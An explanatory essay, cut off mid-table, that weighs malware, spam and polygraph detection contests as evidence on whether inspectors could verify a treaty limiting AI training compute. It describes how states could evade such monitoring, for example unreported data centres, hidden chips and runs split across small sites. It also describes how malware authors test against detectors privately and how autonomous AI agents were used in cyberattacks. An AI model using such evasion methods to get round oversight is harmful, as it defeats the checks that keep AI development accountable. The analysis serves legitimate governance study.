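# Detection contests in malware, spam, fraud, deepfakes and doping as evidence on monitoring an AI treaty

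## The question, and how detection contests are scored

A detection contest is a long-running struggle between people who secretly break a rule and people whose job is to catch them, such as virus writers and antivirus companies, or athletes who dope and the laboratories that test their blood. Researchers have proposed that states agree to limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build, but such a limit would achieve little if a state could sign the agreement and secretly build more powerful systems. No such agreement has ever been in force, so there is no record of inspectors policing one. Evidence on whether inspectors could catch a cheat therefore has to come from other fields, and people now cite detection contests for this purpose.

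Governments have so far agreed on much less. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and a dialogue about the risks. Lonergan points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that neither has any means of enforcement or verification. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers command decisions, not the training of new models. Research on how to check compliance with a real limit has gone further than the diplomacy, though Shih, Song and colleagues describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity in *US-China Verification of Frontier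 AI* (2026).

### An imagined treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full draft text of a possible treaty, and a simplified version of it is a good example to reason about. The treaty would limit compute, the processing power used to make an AI model. Developers make a model in a training run, a huge computation that, for the most advanced models, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

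The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ban would immediately rule out runs like the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To make the limits checkable, the draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

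In the scenario considered here, the United States, China and most other states have signed an AI treaty. Each state declares its data centres, and an inspectorate checks compliance. A state could cheat by leaving some chips out of its declaration or by building a data centre that it never reports. It could also lie about what the chips at a declared site compute, for example by passing off a banned training run as ordinary service to users of an existing model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction, between unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs.

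Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat newly made chips separately from existing ones. If every new chip goes straight from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors have to search only for the chips that existed when the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also doubt that inspections would find a data centre that is underwater or otherwise well hidden.

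### Borrowing a track record

Engineers can calculate how much heat a data centre gives off and whether a satellite would detect it, but they can't use physics to predict how a government will respond once it learns about the satellite. The main reason to consult records of past detection contests is that they include how evaders responded to detection.

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. In a good one, the past cases share with the new case the factors that decided their outcomes. Surface likeness counts for little. One example is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US Department of Energy, which was using polygraphs to screen laboratory staff for spies. In the 57 studies the review committee used to measure accuracy, polygraphs told liars from truth-tellers at rates well above chance. But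 all 57 concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, so the committee refused to apply the result to screening.

A polygraph flag is less reliable in screening employees than in questioning suspects, for several reasons. A suspect answers questions about one known event, while an employee answers generic ones about a whole career. A spy has the motive, and probably the backing, to practise countermeasures, and the people in the studies had no such training. Guilt is also common among suspects and very rare among staff. The National Research Council calculated that a flag from a moderately accurate polygraph is correct 81% of the time if half the suspects are guilty. With the same test and one guilty employee in 1,000, a flag is correct 0.4% of the time.

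A class can also be bad because of how its cases got into the record. Frauds that nobody exposed don't appear in any list of frauds, so a list of famous frauds will always suggest that fraud comes out in the end. Field studies of the polygraph had a similar problem. They often lacked an independent way to establish who had lied, and the committee thought the studies probably overstated the polygraph's accuracy. People can also cherry-pick contests that the detectors won or lost to support the view of a treaty they already hold. The best protection is to compare several contests with different outcomes and ask what made the difference.

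### Flags and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of real violations that a detector flags. It can vary greatly with the kind of violation. One satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but none of the four smaller ones. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags. A lie detector that fails 50 of every 1,000 honest employees has a false alarm rate of 5%. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real violations, and it does not depend on the detector's quality. If there are ten spies on a staff of 10,000, the base rate is 0.1%.

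Most detectors give each case a score, and someone chooses the threshold, the score at which a case is flagged. The scores of innocent and guilty cases overlap (a nervous honest employee can score higher than a calm spy), so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more of the guilty but also flags more of the innocent, and raising it does the reverse.

The National Research Council illustrated this trade-off with a hypothetical staff of 10,000 that includes 10 spies, and a polygraph more accurate than its committee thought real ones could be. When the test is set to flag people readily, it catches 8 spies and wrongly flags 1,598 loyal employees. When it is set to flag fewer people, it wrongly flags only 39 but misses 8 of the 10 spies. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a more accurate test.

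Now give the inspectorate a much better instrument. It examines 10,000 buildings, 10 of which hide a banned data centre, with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. (Ten thousand is a realistic number. One estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the world's data centres with room for about 100 H100s or more at 10,000 to 30,000.)

- Of the 10 real violations, the instrument flags 95%, or 9.5 on average.
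- Of the 9,990 innocent buildings, it flags 5%, or about 500.
- That makes about 509 flags, of which 9.5 are real: 1.9%.

In general, with detection rate *d*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

share of flags that are real = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

A flag from a "95% accurate" detector would be right 95% of the time if half the buildings it checked were violating the treaty, but it is right less often when violations are rarer.

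The formula also shows that an inspectorate can make its flags far more reliable by cutting false alarms than by raising the detection rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% increases the share of flags that are real only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% increases it to about 49%. A second test helps too. If inspectors run another test with the same two rates on the 509 flagged buildings, about 34 stay flagged and 9 of those are real, which is better than one in four. This assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, and they may not. If the first test flagged a bakery because it runs hot all night, any other test that looks for heat will flag it too.

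How much of a problem 500 false flags are depends on how hard each one is to check. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) ran an image classifier over about 19.6 million image tiles of southeastern China. The classifier had averaged 98.2% accuracy on known Chinese sites, but the search still left about 2,100 candidate locations. With these to review, novice analysts finished the search in about 42 minutes on average, some 81 times faster than by eye alone and about as accurately. Missile sites are fairly easy to detect because their launch pads form a recognisable ring, and nobody had laid them out to fool this classifier. Checking an image is also quick, whereas an inspectorate may have to ask to enter another state's military base to check a flag, and it can't ask 500 times.

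The inspectorate also will not know the base rate. The National Research Council could put only rough bounds on the number of spies, and under a treaty the base rate also depends on how good the inspectors are. If they are good, fewer states cheat, so a larger share of the remaining flags are false.

### How evaders answer

These calculations assume that violations stay the same, but evaders change their methods to avoid detection. Their success depends heavily on test access, meaning the ability to try an evasion against the detector, or a copy of it, before using it for real. A malware author who buys the leading antivirus programs can test each new version against them at home and release the first one they miss. An evader without test access has to guess, and one wrong guess may expose the whole project.

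A detector can also get worse without anyone studying it. Drift is when a trained detector loses accuracy because the things it must detect change. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's mail misses more of this year's spam because the sales pitches are new.

Displacement happens when evaders move to an unmonitored channel after someone hardens the monitored one. If inspectors watched every large data centre closely, a state could split a big training run across several small, innocuous-looking ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes this evasion. The detection rate at the large sites would stay excellent, but it would no longer be a good measure of how much evasion inspectors catch overall.

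Detectors have one structural advantage of their own when most evaders depend on a scarce supplier or service, known as a chokepoint. The obvious example for an AI treaty is the chipmaker TSMC, which manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. A state therefore has far less choice about where it gets its chips than about where it hides the building that houses them.

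### Four meanings of winning

The natural way to score a detection contest is by the share of violations caught. This share is hard to measure because it depends on how many violations went undetected. Testers often plant their own violations so that they know the total, but this measures only how well the detector catches tricks they have thought of.

Detection can also be scored by the harm that still gets through. A missed spam message wastes a second of somebody's attention, while a missed data centre might train the model that the treaty exists to prevent. This score also depends on the number of attempts. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which models secret weapons programmes, multiplies the rate of attempts at each moment by the chance of missing them and adds up the result over a planning period. (The paper treats the total as a probability, but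 it is strictly an expected number of undetected attempts, which is nearly the same when attempts are rare.) On this score, deterring 90% of attempts lowers the total as much as cutting the chance of a miss by 90%.

That points to the burden on evaders. A state that has to bury its data centre, smuggle its chips and vet every technician may decide not to bother, even if inspectors would probably have missed it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists deterrence as a separate purpose of verification, alongside catching violations and letting honest parties demonstrate that they comply. The National Research Council likewise allowed that polygraph screening might deter some spies while identifying few or none, provided it doesn't become widely known that nobody ever fails. This kind of deterrence is fragile because it depends on what evaders believe about the test, and a state with an intelligence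 service is better placed than a laboratory employee to find out how well the test works.

The last measure is the time until discovery. Wasil and colleagues want warning signs that are early and reliable, where "early" means before the cheating state has gained any meaningful advantage. If a banned training run takes four months and inspectors find it in the fifth, the model already exists, and someone can carry a copy away on a few drives.

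A made-up case shows how the four measures can give different results. A state hides chips at 20 sites, with 500 in each of 19 rented warehouses and 50,000 under a mountain. Within a year, inspectors find all the warehouses but miss the mountain. They have caught 95% of the violations but done badly on harm, since 84% of the hidden chips are still running. They have done rather well on cost, because the tunnel and its private power station tripled the price of the project. Two years after the mountain site starts up, one of its engineers defects and tells the inspectors everything. The share caught rises to 100%, but the banned model took six months to train and is by then 18 months old.

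## Malware and the services that test it against antivirus software

Malware is software that harms or exploits the computer it runs on, for example by stealing passwords or by encrypting files until the owner pays a ransom. Malware writers and antivirus companies have competed since the 1980s. Their contest is useful for thinking about a treaty because those evading detection range from petty criminals to intelligence services, which have been much better at it.

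### From signatures to machine learning

The first antivirus programs searched every file on a customer's computer for signatures, sequences of bytes that each occurred in a known virus and almost nowhere else. Analysts picked out the signatures from infected files they received, and antivirus companies sent them to customers. Signatures cause few false alarms, but an analyst can't write one until somebody has encountered the malware. They are also easy to defeat, because a malware author can change a file's bytes without changing what the file does.

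Antivirus companies responded by monitoring behaviour. Ransomware can be made to look like anything on disk, but its operators earn nothing unless it encrypts the victim's files, and a program that rewrites thousands of documents in a minute is easy to notice. Some monitors run on the customer's machine, and others run in a sandbox, an isolated computer on which a suspicious file can do no damage. Monitoring behaviour can catch malware that no analyst has seen before, but it causes more false alarms, since a backup program may also touch thousands of documents in a minute.

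The newest method is machine learning. Engineers train a classifier on many files labelled harmful or harmless, and it then scores new files by how closely they resemble each group. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) says the arms race led to the move to machine learning by making the older methods less effective. Commercial products now generally combine all of these methods.

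### Cohen's proof

In *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984), Fred Cohen, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, proved that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, into them. The proof runs by contradiction:

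1. Suppose that a perfect detector D exists. Given any program, D always returns the right answer, "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Write a program P that contains a copy of D and starts by running D on P itself.
3. If D returns "virus", P stops and infects nothing. If D returns "not a virus", P infects other programs.
4. D is therefore wrong about P in both cases, so no perfect detector exists.

This rules out a detector that makes no mistakes on any possible program, which is a much higher standard than anyone needs. A company can still sell a detector that recognises every virus in its collection, or one that blocks every program missing from an approved list, which stops new viruses along with a great deal of harmless software. Once the company has a sample of P, it can also add a signature for it to D. That makes a new detector, and someone can write a new P to defeat it. The theorem guarantees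 that this cycle can always continue, but it doesn't determine who is ahead at any given time.

Step 2 also requires a copy of the detector, D, so an author who cannot get one cannot write P. P is an extreme case of test access. Real malware authors test their virus against an antivirus product beforehand rather than building the product into the virus, and for years they have been able to pay someone else to run the tests.

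### Testing in private

Anyone can upload a suspicious file to VirusTotal, a public multiscanner that Google owns. It runs the file through dozens of antivirus products and displays the results. It also shares the file with security companies, so malware authors who test a file there give it to the people who write new detection signatures, even if no product flags it. Investigators learn from these uploads too. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a software flaw that one criminal group began to exploit in July 2025. Files on VirusTotal helped to show that other groups were exploiting it in the same period.

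Criminals therefore wanted a multiscanner that would not share the files it scanned. A counter-antivirus service runs a customer's file through many antivirus products and reports the results only to the customer. A crypting service disguises malware so that antivirus programs have trouble recognising it. Customers often needed both, and the same people might sell both. Customers were paying to confirm privately that a file would get past antivirus software before they used it on a victim.

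Scan4You was one of the largest counter-antivirus services of its time, according to the US Justice Department. It ran from at least 2009 until 2016 and promised not to share uploads with the antivirus industry. One customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from US shops. Latvian police arrested two of its operators in 2017, and the United States had them extradited. One pleaded guilty, and in 2018 a court in Virginia sentenced the other, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison. Prosecutors argued that the men had helped hackers, so they did not have to show that either man had broken into anything himself.

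The next big target was AVCheck, which the Dutch police called one of the largest such services in the world. On 27 May 2025 American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized it together with three crypting sites. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade, and that such services charged between $15 and $1,000, depending on the number of tests. Investigators had made undercover purchases and linked one of the crypting sites to the makers of the Ryuk ransomware and to at least 37 other investigations across 29 FBI field offices.

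Those 37 investigations are the best argument that shared services are a chokepoint. Otherwise unconnected gangs were paying the same supplier, so one seizure could hinder all of them. CyberScoop's *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown* (2025) reports that the police also seized a server and that data linked to the services led back to ransomware groups. Customers of any service still operating now have reason to suspect that the police run it.

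It is less clear whether the seizures reduced testing or just moved it. The evidence is indirect but mostly suggests that testing moved. AVCheck was already open when Scan4You closed, so Scan4You's customers could switch to it. The Record describes crypting services as widely advertised on criminal forums, and the American prosecutor in the AVCheck case claimed only that there was now "one less provider". A determined malware author can also buy antivirus products and run the tests without a provider. That takes more work and money than a $15 test, which will deter some amateurs but probably not an intelligence service.

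### How trained detectors age

A malware author who tests against last month's detector benefits if the detector's maker is slow to update it. Researchers measure the effect of not updating a detector by training it on old files and testing it on newer ones. *TESSERACT* (2019), by Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues, showed that published detectors for Android malware had looked better than they were. Earlier experimenters had often mixed old and new apps, so a detector could be trained on apps newer than the ones it was tested on. Many had also used test sets with an unrealistically high share of malware.

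Haque, Hossain and colleagues ran a much longer test in *LAMDA* (2025). They collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except for 2015, for which they had no data. About 37% of the apps were malware. They trained four common types of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each year for testing, and never updated the classifiers afterwards. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, performed best on the held-back months. The table gives its results, averaged over the years in each period. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are real, and reaches 100 only if both are perfect.

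| Apps tested | F1 | Malware missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013–2014 | 97.5 | under 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The false alarm rate didn't rise, which makes this kind of failure hard to notice. Suppose a company checks 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malware. When new, the detector would flag about 98 of the 100, along with 24 harmless apps, so 80% of its flags would be right. At the 2018–2025 rates, it would flag 36 of the 100 and 12 harmless apps, and 75% of its flags would still be right. Someone who checked only the flagged apps might conclude that the detector still worked well and that there was less malware to find.

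The decline was not steady. Detection fell sharply between 2016 and 2017 and again between 2023 and 2024, but it was better in 2019–2022 than in 2018. Some malware families barely changed from year to year while others changed a lot, so the detector's age mattered less than what the authors had done in the meantime. The size of the drop also depends on the collection. Haque and colleagues repeated the exercise on an older set of apps called API Graph, training on 2012. There LightGBM missed 22% of the malware from 2013, 48% from 2014 and 45% from 2015 to 2018. (Deepfake detectors have a similar problem with image generators that were missing from their training data.)

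All these numbers are somewhat circular. Haque and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they excluded the rest. They therefore counted malware that evaded every product as harmless, and the apps they excluded were presumably the hardest to classify. *EMBER2024*, a collection of more than 3.2 million files that Robert Joyce and colleagues released in 2025, partly addresses this problem. It includes a separate "challenge" set of malicious files that a group of antivirus products at first failed to detect. This set better tests how well a detector performs against skilled evaders, though a file could enter it only if somebody eventually identified it as malicious.

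No serious company leaves a detector unchanged for ten years, and regular updates help a great deal. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies over 400 experiments: never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, and retraining only when a statistical test indicated that the incoming files had changed. The third policy was far more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining at fixed intervals. Kalný and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind, which needed about 40% fewer retrainings than a fixed schedule and stayed within 0.5% of the schedule's accuracy.

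Retraining a detector requires fresh, correctly labelled examples, and Kalný and colleagues note that the true labels for malware often arrive late. They still arrive in huge numbers, because criminals attack millions of people and some victims send in the file. An AI treaty might produce a handful of confirmed violations in a decade, so an inspectorate could not count on learning from the violations it missed, as malware analysts do.

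### Zero-days and dwell time

Intruders can avoid antivirus scans of their files by entering through a flaw that nobody is watching. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. Charrier and colleagues, who work for Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google counted 22 in August 2026 alone, up from about 11 per month earlier that year and 8 per month in 2025. These counts include only the zero-days that someone found, so they rise both when attackers exploit more flaws and when defenders get better at noticing them.

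Google could name a likely culprit for only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Companies that sell spying tools, mostly to governments, were the likely culprits for 18 of those 42, so a weapon that once required a capable intelligence service can now be bought. Charrier and colleagues attribute at least 10 to Chinese espionage groups and 9 to criminals out for money.

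Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. The most widely cited figures come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of its investigations from 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired by foreign companies under false names. Inspectors who took that long to notice a banned four-month training run would discover it at about the time it finished.

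The long-term trend looks much better for defenders, since the median was 146 days in 2015, according to the security-news site Fixed Intel. Some of that improvement has little to do with detection. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, so the spread of ransomware shortens the median even if monitoring doesn't improve. The median also leaves out undiscovered intrusions.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024, and Fixed Intel reports that an outside party told them in 34%. Much of the remaining 14% is probably ransom notes. Outside parties include police forces, security companies and other victims of the same attacker. Many of the victims they warned had security staff and monitoring software of their own. These warnings tend to come later than victims' own discoveries. A longform.social summary of the same Mandiant report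 gives a median of 25 days before detection for cases that outsiders reported and 9 for those that victims found.

Attackers also switched to other routes when defenders made one harder to use. Email phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving up a password or opening malware, started 22% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2022 and 6% in 2025. Kutscher links the decline to better automated filtering. Over the same period criminals turned to the telephone, and by 2025 calls to employees and help desks started 11% of intrusions. Similarly, browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, well down from 2021 and 2022, while business software and equipment reached a record 48%. Charrier and colleagues think browsers have become harder to attack, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding, which would lower the count too.

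### What AI had changed by late 2026

Kutscher judged that AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025, most of which still resulted from human error and badly run systems. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had already recorded the first real attacks with malware that used AI to change its own behaviour while running. In 2026 the bigger change was in how attackers break into systems. By September, they were using groups of AI agents to scan for weaknesses, fix the agents' own failed attempts and collect passwords. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated criminal who used such a system to compromise thousands of login credentials. Google had not yet seen an attack that ran from start to finish without a human, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns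 Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

Ten weeks later, on 16 November 2026, Google described exploit_agent, a system that Russian-speaking hackers had built from several cooperating AI agents. As Otto explains, it watches for updates to widely used software, works out from each update which flaw the maker has just fixed, and attacks computers whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Nobody has to direct it at any stage. Stolen data on the hackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

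These systems are fast, but they leave recognisable traces and many of their attacks don't work. When the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs for them appeared within days. Most did nothing, and AI had probably written them. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, told reporters that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

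*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) examines 405 samples that involved AI in some way, from programs that merely borrowed an AI company's name to programs that an AI model directs as they run. They were collected by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. Only 12 had turned up on customers' computers, and the company's products blocked all of them. About 97% existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, and most of these seem to have been demonstrations and researchers' experiments. McBroom concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not what it does when it runs, so behaviour monitoring still catches it.

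The company has an interest in that conclusion, and the method favours it. Researchers put their experiments in public collections, while careful criminals keep their malware out, so a sample drawn from these collections will contain little malware meant for real attacks. Malware that got past the company's products without anyone recognising it would not be among the 405. Still, McBroom's finding is compatible with Google's. Google's reports are mainly about how fast attackers get in, and Unit 42 studied the files they might leave once inside. Faster attackers are a problem mainly for owners who take weeks to install a fix, and a better malware detector does little for them.

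### Who is ahead

Defenders stop most mass malware attacks, though no one can say exactly what share. Haque and colleagues cite a figure of 33 million blocked attacks on mobile devices in 2024, but that count doesn't include the attacks that got through. Criminals' spending is better evidence, because they would not pay to disguise their files and check the disguise if ordinary malware got past antivirus software. Defenders do less well at preventing harm. Attempts are so cheap that a criminal can fail almost every time and still make a living, and the successful ones often exploit flaws for which a fix already exists. Attackers also act quickly once they are in. In 2022, when one gang broke in and passed its access to another, the handover took a median of more than eight hours. By 2025 it took 22 seconds, according to Kutscher, so a security team that treats the first alert as minor may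 have no time to reconsider.

States that pick their targets are ahead of the people trying to detect them. They prefer to break in through edge devices, the routers and security appliances that connect an organisation to the internet. Most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers. Charrier and colleagues found that just over half of the zero-days they could attribute to state espionage groups were in edge devices, and they suspect they undercounted attacks on these devices because nobody can monitor them properly. Mandiant attributes the rise in dwell time, the time intruders spend in a network before they are detected, largely to intruders who settle in edge devices.

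States can also get a kind of test access that no criminal service sells. In 2025, spies whom Google links to China broke into technology companies using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that keeps a hidden way into a network open. They sought the companies' designs, possibly including source code, which would let them look for new flaws in products that other organisations rely on. BRICKSTORM intrusions went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete network logs after 90 days, so the record of how the spies had got in was usually gone by the time a victim found the backdoor.

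## Email spam, its filters, and the servers and banks behind it

Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk, usually to sell something or to trick the reader. It overlaps with malware because spammers came to send much of it through botnets, networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. Defenders have done better against spam than against malware, at least in how much of it people have to look at. They have also tried very different methods, from scanning the messages to cutting off the spammers' servers and bank accounts, so their results can be compared.

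### How a Bayesian filter works

Many early filters followed hand-written rules. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) found that a rule flagging any email with the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in one collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of legitimate mail. Because spam is so common, even this crude rule is right about most of the mail it flags (98.5% if half of all mail is spam). But Graham spent about six months adding rules and found the last few percent of spam very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail.

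A Bayesian filter works out from examples which words matter. It begins with the prior odds, the odds that a message is spam before the filter considers its contents. It then multiplies them, for each word, by the number of times likelier that word is to occur in spam than in legitimate mail. Take a message that contains "mortgage" and "meeting", with made-up figures for both:

- Half of all mail is spam, so the prior odds are 1 to 1.
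- "Mortgage" is 20 times as likely to occur in spam, which raises the odds to 20 to 1.
- "Meeting" is half as likely to occur in spam, which lowers them to 10 to 1.
- Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

The multiplication treats each word as independent evidence, but words like "mortgage" and "refinance" tend to appear together, so the filter's probability estimates are often too close to 0 or 1. It can still sort messages well.

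Graham trained a filter of this kind on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each new message, it combined the 15 most telling words and flagged the message if the result was above 90%. Graham counted every appearance of a word in legitimate mail twice, to reduce false alarms, because losing a real message is much worse than seeing another advertisement. The filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate ones. It also used clues that a person writing rules would probably have overlooked. The web code for bright red, "ff0000", turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. (Graham told USENIX in an interview that others had thought of Bayesian spam filtering first, and that this was just a variant that worked well and was easy to build.)

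These results are for one person's mail, and Graham wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own. Graham got a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp, so the word "Lisp" worked almost like a password to that inbox. A spammer had no way to know which words would work for everyone else's inbox. With personal filters, spammers therefore can't test a message against the filters it will face.

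### What a mail provider can see

Big providers such as Gmail can't so easily stop spammers from testing their filters, because a spammer can open an account and send trial messages to it. But the providers can see millions of mailboxes at once, and a message that looks harmless in one mailbox looks odd if 200,000 strangers receive it in the same hour. Users also correct the filter's mistakes. When the first few hundred recipients of a new campaign report it as spam, often within hours, the provider can use their reports to protect everyone else.

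Google said in 2023 that Gmail detected more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). At that rate, up to about 15 million unwanted messages a day would still get through. The figures are Google's own and leave out any misses that nobody noticed.

A spammer who sent less to escape notice would make few sales, because almost nobody who receives spam buys anything. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how few people do by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet in which some infected computers relayed the controllers' orders and others sent the spam. The researchers ran eight relays of their own. As orders passed through, they replaced the link in each message with one to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy, which recorded visits but took no card details. Over 26 days they followed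 one pharmacy campaign from start to finish.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Messages that recipients' mail servers accepted | about 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Visits to its purchase page | 28 | 0.000008% |

If each visit to the purchase page was a sale, as Kanich and colleagues assumed, the spammers needed about 12.4 million messages per sale. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,732. The researchers' relays handled about 1.5% of the botnet, so the researchers estimated that the whole campaign earned around $7,000 a day. At the going rate of just under $80 per million messages, hiring someone to send the messages that produced the 28 orders would have cost over $25,000, roughly ten times what the orders brought in. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners were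 running the pharmacy campaign themselves. The researchers warned strongly against applying their conversion rates to other spam.

The researchers also had Storm send the same spam to test accounts. About 1 pharmacy message in 14,600 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail one. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let in about 1 in 760. Many small mail domains seemed to have no effective filter, so the spammers probably depended on the worst-defended mailboxes.

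As filters caught a larger share of spam, spammers responded by varying their wording and sending more. By 2008 they were sending over 120 billion messages a day, according to an estimate that Kanich and colleagues cite. Graham, however, had predicted that good filters would make spam unprofitable and that spammers would then stop sending it.

### The McColo shutdown

Servers at one Californian hosting company, McColo, controlled six major botnets. Complaints about its customers had achieved nothing. Then the Washington Post investigated McColo and showed its findings to the two companies that connected it to the internet, and both cut it off on 11 November 2008. The infected computers around the world were still running, but they no longer received instructions on what to send.

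Google (2009) measured an immediate 70% fall in spam across its business customers. Spamhaus, which compiles blocklists of computers that send spam, saw delivery attempts fall by about 60%. Other reported falls ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from places that counted spam only after a blocklist had removed the botnets' messages.

Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found something similar in the records of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam that the provider's blocklist caught fell by more than spam overall. Messages to addresses that didn't exist, which are trivial to reject, fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000. A well-run mail server would therefore have stopped much of the vanished spam anyway, and its users would have noticed less change than the headlines suggested.

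Spam came back more slowly than some people expected. Schneier, in *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm*, quotes a forecast that the recovery would take about a week. Martin (2009), in *Spam levels recover*, reports that volumes began to rise after two weeks and took four months to return to their old level. McColo got back online for a few hours through another network, and the botnets it controlled immediately started sending again.

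The same tactic then stopped working. Spammers seemed to be building sturdier botnets and running some of them below full capacity to avoid attention. Spam recovered in less than a month after defenders took down another hosting company, 3FN, in 2009, and in two days after they took down Real Host, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Defenders turned to attacking the botnets directly.

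### Finding the banks

Spam that sells things has to end in a payment. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the route from message to payment. On 27 October 2010, for example, a botnet called Grum sent an email advertising Viagra. The link used a domain name from a Russian registrar, a server in China translated that name into an address, and the shop was on a machine in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey and the bank was in Azerbaijan. Ten days after the researchers placed an order, a package arrived from Chennai, India.

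The people who sent such messages were mostly salespeople on commission. An affiliate programme ran the shop, took the payments and arranged delivery, and it paid the spammer 30–50% of each sale. Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and used software to visit the linked sites. They identified 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands that sold drugs, counterfeit software or fake luxury goods. They then tried to place 120 orders, and 76 got as far as a bank's authorisation, which revealed the bank collecting the money for each.

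Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. One of them, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60%. The banks were harder to replace than other parts of the business, some of which were also concentrated. A single Russian registrar, NauNet, had supplied almost 40% of the advertised domain names.

| What the spammer loses | Who can supply another | Cost and delay |
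|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1; minutes |
| Web server | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers | From about $30 a month; almost at once |
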